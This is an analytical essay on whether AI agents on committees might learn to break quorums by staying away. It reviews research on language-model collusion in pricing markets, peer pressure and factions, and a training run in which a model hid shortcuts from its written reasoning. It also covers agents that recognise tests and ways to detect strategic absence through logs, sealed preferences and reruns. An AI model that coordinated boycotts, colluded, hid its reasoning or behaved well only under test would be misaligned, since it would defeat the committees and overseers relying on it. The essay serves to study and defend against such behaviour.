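The example is unusually favourable to absence, because voting no can never defeat the motion. Suppose instead that each of the five supporters misses one vote in ten at random, and that tied votes fail. If all four agents vote, they defeat the motion whenever a supporter is missing, which happens 41% of the time. If only one agent stays away, the motion passes four to three when exactly four supporters attend, which happens 33% of the time. When the other agents miss 10% of votes, staying away lowers an agent's average payoff by 0.23. It raises the payoff only when their absence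 rate passes about 34%.

Independent agents that start at 10% would therefore learn to vote, even without a reward for attending. Agents that share a draw would still learn to stay away, because a full boycott blocks the motion every time, compared with 41% of the time if they all vote.

### Networks that exploit voting rules

Neural networks can learn to vote strategically even with little information about the other voters. For *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (2024), Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit trained more than 100,000 small networks to do so. Each network acted as one voter in elections with 5 to 21 voters, three to six candidates and one of eight voting rules. Its input was its own preferences and a summary of everyone's, such as each candidate's number of first places or which candidates would win head-to-head. The researchers calculated the best ballots for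 each election in advance and trained the network to choose one of them.

Large enough networks given only the head-to-head winners learned to gain an advantage under all eight rules in two of the three models of voters' preferences. The Borda rule, which gives candidates points for their place on each ballot, was easy to exploit. Instant runoff was much harder, although a voter with full information could often exploit it. In the third model, which represents voters and candidates as points on a plane, even the best networks could not gain an advantage under three of the rules.

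An opponent on a committee also has to act on rough information, so these results make strategic absence more plausible. But the networks had to submit a ranking, so they could not stay away. Each one acted alone and learned to choose a good ballot from the researchers' answer key rather than by trial and error. Four agents learning only from results would first have to be absent together by chance before they could learn that it works. Holliday and colleagues leave coalitions and trial-and-error learning to future work.

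There is less evidence about language models. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 600 elections of five voters each. The model sees the other four ballots and submits its own. In half of the elections, an insincere ballot would get it a better result, and in the other half none would. The researchers have not yet published any results from language models, but they calculated how random ballots would perform. A random ballot improves the result in 22% of the elections where that is possible, and it is insincere in 93% of those where insincerity cannot help. A model that votes strategically should improve the result much more often and cast far fewer pointless insincere ballots.

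Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, tested how the language model Qwen3-Next-80B votes. It filled all three seats in a negotiation, and in each seat its instructions were to do as well as possible for a different group. One of the three negotiators picked a plan, which took effect only if all of them voted yes. In the main experiment, the voters approved all 37 plans that benefited everyone. Each of the other 83 plans would have reduced one group's points, and that group's representative always voted no.

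The model was worse at anticipating these vetoes. When it chose the plan, it usually picked one that gave its own group a large gain but was bound to fail, so only 6 of 60 plans passed. When its instructions also listed how many groups would gain from each plan, 31 of 60 passed. The model may have started to count votes, or it may just have picked plans listed as benefiting three groups.

A boycott also depends on predicting what others will do. If Ali's result carries over, a routine notice to members, such as "five attending, quorum six", could make a boycott more likely because agents would not have to work out the count themselves. The experiment did not test this, because nobody could stay away. Staying away would also have had no advantage over voting no, since a single no vote was enough to defeat a plan.

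### Coordination without an agreement

The closest evidence that agents can learn to act together without an agreement comes from simulated markets. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that two simple learning programs could settle on prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages. Sara Fish and colleagues later found the same with language models told to maximise long-run profit. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes such results as arising "without explicit human design to collude". A boycott that emerged from training would also fit that description.

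In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much this depends on the number and mix of agents. Two agents built on the model DeepSeek-R1 and told to value future profit set prices 22% above the competitive level. The figure was 36% with three agents, 11% with four and 3% with five. Differences between two agents also weakened collusion. The increase fell to 10% when one cared only about immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its competitor's prices. A difference in model size hardly mattered, because the smaller model followed the larger.

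In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four sellers in each market and varied which models ran them. The models were all the cheapest versions their developers offered, with reasoning at its lowest setting. The table shows how much of a monopoly's extra profit the sellers captured when all four used the same model.

| Model behind all four sellers | Share of the extra monopoly profit |
|---|---|
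| Claude | 79% |
| Gemini | 72% |
| DeepSeek | 24% |
| GPT | None |

The GPT sellers did not compete hard, and their prices drifted above even the monopoly level without settling. Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Sellers in mixed markets that included Gemini colluded more than expected from how each model behaved in same-model markets, while sellers in those that included Claude colluded less. Only the market with one seller of each model was significantly less collusive than the average same-model market. Seating agents from several developers on a committee may therefore not be enough to prevent coordination.

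A boycott is harder for agents to discover than a high price. Two sellers that each raise their price a little can both earn a little more, so they can reach a high price step by step. But three opponents that stay away gain nothing if the fourth attends. A boycott is easier to maintain, however, because an opponent that abandons a successful one lets the motion pass and gains nothing except any reward for attending. In Lee's market, by contrast, a seller that undercut three rivals charging the monopoly price could raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 a round.

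### Group pressure and factions

Agents that talk to one another before a vote might learn to boycott it without thousands of failed attempts, because one could propose the boycott and the others could agree. Several experiments show that language models are easily swayed by their peers, though this influence could work for or against a boycott.

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026), one agent answered questions after reading the opinions of five others, some of which had secret instructions to argue for a particular wrong answer. Most models withstood one or two such agents, but their accuracy collapsed when there were three. With all five arguing for the wrong answer, Gemma3 12B was right less than 10% of the time. On the committee of nine, an agent that opposes a motion hears from five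 supporters and only three other opponents. If it follows the majority, it will vote yes, which ends the boycott. In a private discussion among the four opponents, three that favour a boycott could well persuade the fourth.

An agent may also misjudge what the others want. In *Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026), groups of four agents considered 480 cases and chose to proceed, block, or defer for review. They first decided in private, then again after seeing vague comments that hinted at a group view. Accuracy fell for all nine models, by 13 to 48 percentage points. Qwen-2.5-7B fell the most, from 77% to 29%, but recovered fully when the agents saw one another's private decisions. Vague hints that other opponents of a proposal will stay away might similarly start a boycott, even if none of them had planned one.

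Agents that give in to a majority may not have changed their assessment. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of agents that had yielded to a unanimous majority. In three of the four models studied, some of these agents still represented the premise behind their original answer. A unanimous yes vote may therefore include opponents that would act differently in a private discussion.

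Language models also form voting blocs when they have no incentive to. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) had groups of 9 to 25 agents elect a leader, which took three quarters of the votes, or choose a member to remove, which took about two thirds. All the agents shared one goal, and none gained by favouring its own model family. They still split into factions by model family in all 24 of the main experiments where labels showed them each agent's family, but in none of the 12 without labels.

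The factions followed the labels even when the researchers shuffled the labels or replaced them with colours. This suggests that four opponents who share a visible label could find it easier to act as a bloc, even if different models run them. But blocs also made agreement harder. Groups of 12 agents that had to remove members succeeded 83% of the time without labels and 50% with them.

Agents could not have boycotted these votes, because the instructions for removing a member make voting mandatory and state that "Abstaining is not allowed". When the software could not read an agent's reply after several attempts, which happened in at most 0.05% of turns, it recorded a substitute action.

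The wording of a vote may influence an agent as much as the other agents around it do. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on two logically equivalent descriptions of a threshold vote in which an individual's interest conflicted with the group's. The agents could not communicate. They chose one of the two options 4.3% of the time under one description and 68.8% under the other.

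Neither option was to stay away from a vote, but a shift of that size in how often agents stay away would greatly change the learning calculation. Four independent agents that each stay away 4.3% of the time are all absent about once in 290,000 votes. If each stays away 68.8% of the time, they are all absent in more than one vote in five. Whoever writes the agents' instructions could make a boycott likely without intending to.

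### Why agents may simply vote

The best reason to doubt this will happen is that developers train agents to complete tasks, and a committee member's task is to vote. An agent trained this way might never consider staying away, even if the rules clearly reward it.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) offers some support. It tests whether agents can tell when to act and when to hold back, for example because an action would be harmful or the evidence does not justify it. In one task that called for holding back, frontier models behaved in four different ways, only one of which counted as success. The test concerns caution rather than strategy, but an agent that struggles to hold back when it should is not an obvious candidate to boycott a vote.

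Agents also seem to vote reliably when asked. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents voted on rules for a shared resource. In one part of the study, 2,382 of the 2,400 planned ballots were usable. The other 18 were all assigned to two Mistral models, and were missing because the request failed or the software could not read the reply.

Many systems make it difficult for agents to abstain. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes agents that settle bets on real events and must answer yes or no, even when the evidence is missing. It proposes letting them abstain, because the forced answers cause mistakes. If developers follow that advice, they will also give agents a way to abstain strategically.

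The low odds of agents discovering a boycott by chance strengthen the sceptical case. If four agents each independently miss one vote in a thousand, all four will miss the same vote once in a trillion votes, so training would almost never reward a boycott. A developer could make this even less likely by giving missing ballots a low score.

But the habit of voting gives a committee little protection against an operator who tells the agents to stay away from a vote. An agent with a strong goal and a long time to think might also overcome the habit, and Ali's experiment suggests that a single extra line of information can make a large difference.

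Training could also reinforce absences that look like faults. A model that reasons for too long can reach its length limit before it votes. If copies of the model tend to do this on the same difficult motions, and their missing votes happen to block motions they oppose, training could reward the long reasoning. The model would then learn to run out of space without ever choosing to be absent. When a server failure causes the absence, there is no model behavior for training to reinforce.

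### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether AI agents break a quorum. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) describes a system in which agents vote on binding rules and humans set the minimum quorums. It notes that an earlier study of voting methods for language models included only sincere voters and left out strategic voting and hostile blocs.

Existing studies might miss a boycott because they usually treat missing votes as noise. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) collects votes from 28 models on several subjects. It excludes a model from the results for any subject on which more than 15% of the model's votes are unreadable. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues count an unreadable ballot as a sincere vote, so that a model can never benefit from casting one. That is sensible for their purpose,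 but a test of quorum-breaking would have to count missing votes as absences and apply the quorum.

A suitable test would use the committee of nine, with five scripted members who always vote yes and four AI agents representing departments that oppose the motion. Each agent can vote yes, vote no, abstain or leave the meeting, and the software records technical failures separately. The table lists what researchers should vary.

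| What to vary | Settings | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Voting rule | Participation quorum of six; participation quorum of five; approval quorum of five | Whether agents leave only when it helps them |
| Payoffs | A stated goal but no points; points for blocking the motion; points for attending as well | How strong an incentive they need, and what cancels it |
| Communication | None; public messages; a private channel for opponents | Whether they need to make a plan |
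| Model mix | Four copies of one model; two pairs; four different models; labels visible or hidden | Whether copies or factions coordinate more easily |
| Origin of the tactic | A direct order to leave; the rules alone; training on results | Which of the three ways produces boycotts |

The most useful comparison is between participation quorums of six and five. The instructions would differ only in that number, but with a quorum of five the supporters can act alone, so opponents gain nothing by leaving. Agents that leave equally often in both cases are not responding to the quorum.

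A further test would identify agents that have learned only to leave whenever they oppose a motion. Suppose four scripted members support the motion, five agents oppose it and the quorum is four. The opponents win by five votes to four if they all vote, but lose if they all leave, because the four supporters still make a quorum. An agent that understands the rules should stay and vote no.

Researchers should measure how often each agent leaves and how often the committee lacks a quorum. Four agents that each leave 10% of the time, independently of one another, would all leave together in about one vote in 10,000. They would probably never block a motion in 3,000 votes, even though each would leave about 300 times. If all four leave together much more often than that, they are coordinating or responding to the same cue. Varying the order and wording of their instructions would help show which.

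Before each vote, the agents should also predict the result under several patterns of attendance. Their predictions would distinguish agents that choose not to boycott from those that don't understand how a boycott works. The agents' written reasoning may help too, but it is weaker evidence than their behaviour because, as Lee warns, a model's stated reasons may not reflect what produced its action.

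The strongest evidence against the worry would be that capable agents correctly predict the effect of leaving, stand to gain from it, can talk in private, and still attend as often with a quorum of six as with a quorum of five. The equivalent for training would be that four copies of one model, given identical instructions and no reward for attending, still don't leave more often after tens of thousands of votes. The test needs many votes because even 300 without a single absence would be compatible with a true absence rate of up to about 1%. If agents boycott votes only when directly ordered to, the danger comes from operators rather than from anything the agents learn.

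Failure by a small model would be much weaker evidence. The agents in Lee's markets used the minimum reasoning setting, and many of the agents in the group-pressure experiments ran on models that are now old or small. The test should include the strongest models available and give them time to reason, since they are the most likely to work out the tactic from the rules.

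## Can strategic absence be told from doubt or failure?

In an experiment, researchers can order an agent to leave, or change the quorum and observe the effect. But a committee whose agent has just missed a close vote has only an attendance record, which looks the same whether the agent stayed away to break the quorum, was unsure how to vote or had gone offline.

Political scientists have the same difficulty with legislators. Fortunato and Provins (2017), in *Compensation, Opportunity, and Information*, report that members of Alabama's lower house took no position on more than 24% of roll-call votes in 1999–2000, while members of Wisconsin's missed fewer than 1%. They name three possible causes: strategy, too little information to decide, and not being in the chamber. Their data cover over seven million chances to vote in 99 state chambers, and their argument is mostly about the two non-strategic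 causes. They argue that members vote if they are willing and able to turn up and work out a position, which may depend on their pay, outside jobs and access to information.

### Statistical models of absence

Most methods for estimating legislators' views from their votes ignore the missing ones. They assume that a member's reasons for missing a vote have nothing to do with how the member would have voted. Rosas and Shomer (2008), in *Models of Nonresponse in Legislative Politics*, dropped that assumption and estimated voting and absence together. *Operationalizing Legislative Bodies* (2022), a review of such methods, gives their two equations. For member i and motion j,

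vote score = μⱼ + αⱼβᵢ + γⱼcᵢ + chance

absence score = ηⱼ + δⱼcᵢ + chance.

The member favours the motion if the vote score is above zero, and casts no recorded vote if the absence score is above zero. β is the member's position on a political scale, and c is the member's general tendency to miss votes. For each motion, μ is its basic popularity, η is how often people miss it, and α, γ and δ are the weights on β and c. Each chance term is a draw from a normal distribution.

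If γ is zero, a tendency to miss votes is unrelated to support for the motion, and analysts can safely ignore the absences. Suppose that γ = −1, μ = 0, η = −1.28 and δ = 0.76, and that two members both have β = 0. The member with c = 0 misses the vote 10% of the time and favours the motion 50% of the time, while the member with c = 1 misses it 30% of the time and favours it 16% of the time. The recorded votes then slightly overstate support for the motion, because the member more likely to oppose it is absent more often.

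Rosas and Shomer applied the model to Argentina's Congress in 1993–95, where 32% of votes went unrecorded. They assumed that members of the same party from the same province were similarly likely to miss votes. The model performed adequately compared with one that treated absences as random, but the data included too few roll calls to generalise from.

Rosas, Shomer and Haptonstahl (2015), in *No News is News*, built a version for members with "competing principals", such as party leaders who want a yes and voters who want a no. By missing the vote, a member avoids openly defying either. Using simulated and real data, they found that modelling such absences can noticeably improve estimates of what members want. But they warn that analysts can't choose between models by checking which fits the data better, because two models can fit the recorded votes equally well and still disagree about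 the absentees. Analysts therefore need to start with a theory of why members stay away, and Rosas and Shomer concede that such assumptions "are not readily verifiable".

The wrong theory of missed votes could badly mislead a committee. Rodríguez and Moser, whose work the review also describes, treat a missing vote as a position halfway between yes and no. That fits a legislator who wants to offend nobody, but not a quorum-breaker, who stays away because absence does more damage to the motion than a no vote.

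### Absent from one vote, present for the next

The political scientists Morse and Coggins used a simpler method to look for strategic absences in the UN General Assembly. They counted an absence as strategic if the country voted on another resolution the same day. Between 1990 and 2021 the Assembly held roll-call votes on 2,436 resolutions. Countries missed about 10% of their chances to vote, and about 3% of all chances were strategic absences by this definition. The average resolution had six strategic absences, and the most avoided resolution had 70.

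These absences were linked to political alignment. Countries not allied with the United States were more likely to skip votes that the US State Department considered important, while American allies were less likely to. When the United States voted yes and Russia voted no, the odds of a strategic absence were about 1.5 to 1.7 times as high as otherwise. When their positions were reversed, the odds were lower than usual. A State Department official told the researchers that the Security Council's permanent members quietly encourage small countries to stay away when those countries are under pressure from both sides.

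A country was also more likely to skip a vote if many others skipped it, but not if many others abstained. In 1992, 58 countries missed the vote on a resolution on Antarctica but voted on the items immediately before and after it.

Morse and Coggins allowed for innocent causes of absence. Some of their models include national wealth and delegation size, and they recorded which countries had fallen so far behind on their dues that they could lose their votes. More than 60 countries have temporarily lost their votes since 1990, much as an AI agent might be unable to vote because its credential had expired. But the absentees in the study mostly wanted to avoid offending a powerful country, not to break a quorum, and nearly all important resolutions pass. The effects are also small. When the United States voted yes and Russia voted no, the chance of a strategic absence rose by about 0.2 percentage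 points, which the researchers could detect only because they had more than 400,000 observations.

A committee could borrow the same-day rule. If an agent votes on items three and five but misses item four, a day-long outage didn't cause the absence. But item four may have been the hardest on the agenda, and the agent may have been unsure how to vote or reached its length limit. The rule would wrongly count either absence as strategic.

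### Empty seats without a plan

Absences can stop a legislature from acting even when nobody appears to have intended it. After losing the November 2026 elections, Republicans had until 3 January to use their majority in the US House. In the week of 16 November, 14 of them missed votes. Santaliz (2026) reported in *Johnson urges Republicans to show up to work* that this left Speaker Mike Johnson without the numbers to advance bills that only his party supported. Rosenberg (2026) reported in *Republican Hopes Fade for Passing Major Lame-Duck Priorities* that leaders cancelled a procedural vote on two Republican bills and sent everyone home early.

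These absences don't look like quorum-breaking, because the House had a quorum throughout and the absentees hurt their own party. Nine Republicans and three Democrats missed every vote that week, whatever the subject. On 19 November the House passed a health bill by 401 votes to none, and the 32 members who missed it could not have gained anything by staying away. Eleven of the 14 Republicans were not returning to Congress in January, so they may have lost interest, although this is hard to judge without knowing how many of their colleagues were also leaving. Some absences had a plain explanation. *Mike Johnson faces fresh attendance setback ahead of final House votes* (Skinner, 2026) reported that Stephanie Bice of Oklahoma would miss the first week of December after two unexpected operations.

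The 32 absentees were 7.4% of the members, which is not unusual. *Collective contributions to polarized voting* (2025) reports that the average US senator misses 5–10% of roll calls. A normal level of absence can therefore make a narrow majority lose votes. A Republican who disliked one of the two cancelled bills could also have stayed away on purpose that week without standing out.

### What each explanation predicts

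Strategy, doubt and failure should leave different patterns in an AI agent's record. The table assumes a participation quorum.

| | Strategy | Doubt | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the agent is most often absent | It opposes the motion and its absence could break the quorum | The question is hard or unfamiliar | Servers are down or busy, or the documents are very long |
| Which agents are absent together | Those on the same side | Those with the same model or information | Those on the same server or software |
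| Motions the agent supports | It attends | It is absent about as often as on motions it opposes | It is absent about as often as on motions it opposes |
| The quorum drops to a number that supporters can fill alone | It attends | No change | No change |

Strategic absence, doubt and failure can produce similar patterns of missed votes. If four copies of one model work for the same operator, they probably favor the same side, have the same doubts and run on the same server, so any of the three could explain why they are absent together. Close votes are often on hard questions, so an honest agent may miss more votes when its absence matters most.

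A better clue is whether the agent favours or opposes the motions it misses. Supporters never gain by staying away, so a strategic agent has no reason to miss motions it favours. An unsure agent, however, should miss motions it leans toward about as often as those it leans against. A strategic opponent should also attend when the others already make a quorum and a no vote would force a tie. An agent that reliably attends those votes but misses the ones where it would complete the quorum is behaving as if it had calculated how its attendance affects the result.

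### How many votes a test needs

Suppose an agent misses 10% of ordinary votes, and the committee suspects that it misses 30% of exposed votes, meaning those in which its absence could break the quorum. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power) and no more than a 5% chance of finding one that doesn't exist (its significance level). The number of votes needed of each kind is then

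n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8) + 0.84 × √(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7)]² / (0.3 − 0.1)² ≈ 62.

Here 0.2 is the average of the two absence rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for the 5% level and 80% power. The committee needs 124 votes in all, more than many committees hold in a year.

| Absence rate in ordinary votes | Absence rate in exposed votes | Votes needed of each kind |
|---|---|---|
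| 10% | 20% | 199 |
| 10% | 30% | 62 |
| 10% | 50% | 20 |
| 1% | 30% | 24 |

If a committee decides one motion a week and one in five is exposed, it will take six years to collect 62 exposed votes. If it uses all its ordinary votes instead of an equal number, 34 exposed and 136 ordinary votes are enough, but collecting them still takes more than three years. The operator will probably have replaced the model by then.

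Fixing servers and unreadable ballots may be an easier way to improve detection. As the bottom row of the table shows, cutting ordinary absences from 10% to 1% reduces the number of votes needed by more than half, because strategic absences are easier to see when there are few innocent ones.

Pooling the records of several agents helps only if they miss votes independently. If four agents always miss the same votes, their combined record contains no more evidence than one agent's record.

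### Logs and sealed preferences

Software can leave evidence that an absent person doesn't. A committee's voting system can log when it sent a ballot, whether the agent's server acknowledged it, when the model started and stopped, why it stopped, and whether a readable reply arrived. The committee can use these entries to tell an expired credential from a deliberate command to leave the meeting, and sometimes to identify who gave the command. If an operator disconnects three agents a minute after the attendance list appears, the committee has reason to be suspicious without seeing 62 votes. A log might also explain SKAI's one missed meeting, which the fund's annual report attributes only to "objective reasons".

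An operator can edit its own logs, or switch off a server and call it an outage, so the committee should keep a separate copy of the logs. Logs are also better evidence of how a vote went missing than of why. If an agent has learned in training to keep reasoning until it hits its length limit on motions it opposes, each log entry will look like an ordinary failure. An investigator would have to check whether these failures occur mainly on motions the agent opposes.

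To tell strategic absence from doubt or failure, the committee needs to know how the absent agent would have voted. It could ask every agent to record its intended vote, and how sure it is, before anyone knows who will attend. The software would seal each answer by publishing a digital fingerprint of it, which would no longer match if someone changed the answer later. After the result, the committee would open the sealed answers and compare them with the attendance list. An agent that sealed a confident no and then missed the vote is more suspect than one that sealed "unsure". If an agent sent neither a sealed answer nor a vote, a fault that began before the meeting is more likely.

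The timing of a stated intention is essential, because a delegation that already knows the result can claim whichever intention is most convenient. Heraty and Kilby's *Understanding Vote Switching in the UN* describes how a country in the General Assembly can tell the UN Secretariat after a vote how it had meant to vote, and the official record notes the change.

A sealed preference may still be false, because an agent that plans to leave and expects someone to open the seal can write "unsure" every time. If the committee has the agent's practice results, it can check this answer against them, since in Karge's model of honest abstention those results determine how confident the agent should be. The committee can also put the same motion to the agent again without the option of leaving. If the agent says it is unsure only when a walkout could succeed, its doubt is not very believable.

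### Rerunning the meeting

An investigator can come close to rerunning an AI agent's decision under a different quorum. The investigator restores the instructions, documents and messages that the agent had before the vote, lowers the quorum from six to five, and runs the agent again to see whether it still stays away. This can't be done with human legislators, such as the members of the Texas House who broke quorum in August 2025.

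On the committee with five steady supporters and four opposing agents, an agent seems to be responding to the quorum if it leaves when the quorum is six and stays when it is five.

An agent may only be responding to a changed character in the text. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, tested how stable committees of language models are. They used 12 policy questions on subjects such as immigration, health and climate. Five agents discussed each question for 20 rounds and divided their support among three options.

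In one set of tests, the researchers ran a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on their own hardware and removed all randomness, so exact reruns gave identical results. They prepared 20 versions of each question: the original, ten rewordings and nine formatting changes. The facts and options stayed the same, but the committee's final recommendation often changed. On several questions, the recommendation was more stable when the agents judged without discussion.

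A second set of tests used commercial models through their developers' servers. The researchers repeated the same meeting about 20 times with the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, at zero. The runs drifted apart, although many users expect nearly identical results at that setting. The table shows the results for a question about health policy. Its figures for the growth in average distance between runs from round 3 to round 20 are calculated from the researchers' estimated rates.

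| Committee | Growth rate per round | Distance between runs grows by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no assigned roles | 0.0221 | 1.5 |
| One model, assigned roles | 0.0541 | 2.5 |
| Mixed models, no assigned roles | 0.0947 | 5.0 |
| Mixed models, assigned roles | 0.0519 | 2.4 |

The runs drifted apart partly because agents kept reacting to earlier arguments. When each agent saw only the last three arguments instead of the last 15, the runs drifted apart more slowly on all four questions tested. An investigator should therefore rerun one agent at a time, keeping the other members' messages fixed, instead of restarting the whole discussion.

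These agents could not leave the meeting, and the models are weak by the standards of late 2026, so the results don't measure how erratic attendance would be. But they are reason enough not to trust a single rerun, because an agent that left at a quorum of six and stayed at five might have stayed in a second run at six.

A sound comparison needs a baseline. Suppose an investigator prepares 20 harmless rewordings of the meeting papers and runs each with a quorum of five and a quorum of six. The agent leaves under both quorums in four versions and stays under both in five. In ten versions it leaves only when the quorum is six, and in one it leaves only when the quorum is five. The agent's choice therefore differed between quorums in 11 versions, which split ten to one. If the change of quorum had no real effect, a split at least that uneven would happen about 1.2% of the time.

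The investigator should also lower the quorum from five to four. Five supporters can meet either quorum on their own, so this change shouldn't matter to a strategic agent. If attendance shifts just as much, the agent is reacting to the stated quorum rather than to what it could gain by leaving.

### Asking the agent why

An alternative is to ask the agent, or to read the reasoning it wrote before the vote, but either explanation may be an excuse, as diplomats' explanations can be. When Israel missed a 2014 vote on Crimea, it blamed a strike at its foreign ministry, and American officials did not accept the explanation.

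Training can make a language model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise the content of a model's reasoning.

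A committee would risk the same mistake if it punished agents for writing that they planned to break a quorum, because the agents might still break quorums while writing about something else. Written reasoning is still worth reading. If an agent writes before the vote that it plans to leave, and then does, that is strong evidence that the absence was strategic. If it doesn't mention a plan, that is much weaker evidence that it had none. An explanation the agent gives after the vote deserves the least weight, because it may have little connection with what caused the absence.

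### Agents that recognise a test

Reruns can also mislead because an agent might recognise that a meeting isn't real and attend faithfully only during the test. Invented company names, motions that seem designed to tempt it, or a date that doesn't match the documents could reveal the test. Papers from a real meeting contain fewer clues, but an agent that remembers past meetings may notice that it has already considered the motion.

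A committee that wants to know whether an agent's absences are strategic shouldn't announce a false quorum at a real meeting, because the other members rely on the announcement too. It can instead compare the agent's attendance across real meetings. On some days an extra supporter attends and a boycott can't work. If an agent that opposes the motion attends on those days and stays away on the others, that is evidence of strategic absence, and the agent can't dismiss the meetings as a test because they are real. However, the committee has to wait for enough such days to occur.

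Suppose an agent misses 30% of exposed votes in real meetings but attends every rerun. It may be missing votes strategically and have recognised the reruns. But a rerun also removes technical faults such as a busy server or an expired credential, so an agent that missed votes because of those faults would show the same pattern. It may be possible to tell the two explanations apart from the logs. In general, leaving during a well-controlled rerun is stronger evidence that an agent is acting strategically than attending is evidence that it isn't.

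### False accusations

Even a well-designed test will flag some honest agents as boycotters. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, half the false alarms are for unusually good attendance in exposed votes, so an honest agent has a 2.5% chance of being flagged as a boycotter. If a company checks 20 honest agents, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will be flagged.

When strategic absence is rarer, a larger share of flagged agents are innocent. Suppose ten agents in 1,000 are strategic. A test with 80% power catches eight of them but also flags about 25 of the 990 honest ones, so three out of four flagged agents are innocent. The proportion would be higher if exposed votes were on harder questions, because honest agents would then miss more of them. A suspicious attendance record therefore justifies checking the logs and running the paired comparison, but not imposing a penalty.

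A rule that is too cautious about reporting absences can miss coordinated ones. *Feature Engineering for US State Legislative Hearings* (2021) describes software that identifies absent legislators from transcripts. It marks members absent if they neither speak nor answer in a roll-call vote. Its designers considered a false report worse than a missed one. If more than 60% of a committee seems to be absent, the software treats the meeting as unusual and marks nobody absent. That makes sense for a short hearing at which most members had no reason to speak. But if a committee of people and AI agents applied the same rule to its agents, and treated every mass disappearance as an outage, enough agents leaving together would avoid the questions that an agent leaving alone would face.

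## Which rules remove the gain from staying away?

A committee can rarely prove why an agent was absent, so changing the rules may work better than investigating. The table uses the earlier committee of nine, with three opponents and six supporters, each absent 10% of the time. Its first row shows the gap between boycotting and voting no under the current rules. A remedy should close that gap, preferably without making every motion easier to block.

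| Rule | A boycott blocks the motion | Three no votes block it |
|---|---|---|
| Participation quorum of five | 11.4% | 1.6% |
| Approval quorum of five | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| Approval quorum of four | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Participation quorum of five, with supporters absent only 1% of the time | 0.15% | 0.002% |
| No quorum | 0.0001% | 1.6% |

An approval quorum of five closes the gap by raising the lower figure, because the motion then fails whenever two supporters are missing, whatever the opponents do. With an approval quorum of four, the gap closes because the higher figure falls. Although its threshold is lower, this rule can be stricter than the participation quorum of five, under which a single yes vote can carry a motion if four other members abstain.

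If a committee has no quorum, opponents gain nothing by staying away, but a handful of members can decide for everyone. AI agents increase this risk because they are available at any hour. Someone who controls three of them could call a vote at three in the morning and win it while the human members are asleep. A committee without a quorum therefore needs a notice period before votes.

Remote voting and substitutes reduce absences among supporters without changing the quorum. If each supporter is absent only 1% of the time, a boycott works about once in 700 votes. That is still about 75 times as often as voting no works, but both chances are tiny. But if three of the six supporters are agents on one server that is down 1% of the time, a boycott works about 1% of the time. Substitutes also give power to whoever appoints them, so members should name theirs before they know what the motion is.

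### Approval quorums and their critics

Under an approval quorum, a no vote is never worse than an absence. Maniquet and Morelli argue that a body should use an approval quorum even if it cares about participation. They imagine a planner who wants a reform to pass if its supporters outnumber its opponents and the two groups together make up at least a fraction q of the population. They prove that an approval quorum of q gives the planner's preferred result for a wider range of opinion than a participation quorum of q, because under the approval quorum, opponents who outnumber the supporters always vote and win.

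That advantage exists only if supporters can reach q alone and still be outnumbered. This is impossible when q is at least half the committee, so the two rules work equally well. Most committees, including the nine-member one with a quorum of five, have quorums in that range.

The argument also depends on judging each rule by the worst result that stable voting behaviour can produce. Suppose the quorum q is 50%, 40% of people support a reform, 30% oppose it, and the planner wants it to pass. Under a participation quorum, the reform passes if the opponents vote and fails if they boycott, and both patterns are stable in the model. Under an approval quorum, it always fails. A planner who expects opponents to vote sincerely could reasonably prefer the participation quorum.

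Maniquet and Morelli accept in a footnote that the difference between the two quorums disappears if leaders mobilise voters as groups. This matters more for AI agents, because an operator with three agents on a committee is such a leader. Under an approval quorum of five, the operator has an 11.4% chance of blocking the motion whether the agents vote or not, so it might keep them offline to save computing power.

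Vorobyev and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering the effort of voting. If an approval quorum is more than half the membership, a no vote can never change the result. On a committee of nine, for example, four opponents cannot outvote five members who have said yes. Opponents will then abstain if voting takes even a little effort. In calculations for small electorates, they find that when the quorum is more than half the membership, a participation quorum usually leaves voters better off than an equally strict approval quorum, counting both the results and the effort of voting. When support varies from one decision to the next, they favour an approval quorum close to half the number of voters, or no quorum. On the committee of nine, four is the approval quorum closest to half that still allows a no vote to affect the result.

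Under an approval quorum, an opponent no longer gains by disconnecting but can gain by keeping supporters from voting for the motion. If the quorum is five and the motion has six supporters, anyone can defeat it by taking two of them offline or persuading two of them that they are unsure.

If there are more than two options, the committee can apply the requirement to each one. *Quorum in the Debian Voting System* describes how this works at Debian, a free operating system whose developers vote on its policies. An option drops out unless enough voters approve of it, regardless of total turnout.

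### Letting opponents block by turning up

A committee that wants to protect minorities can let them block a motion by voting against it. Under a rejection quorum of three, any three no votes defeat the motion. The three opponents then always win if they vote and almost never win if they stay away.

Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues recommend a rejection quorum for decisions that need broad agreement. In their laboratory, it increased voting by outnumbered opponents. It also makes behaviour easier to predict, because their model has a single equilibrium under this rule, whether or not some people enjoy voting.

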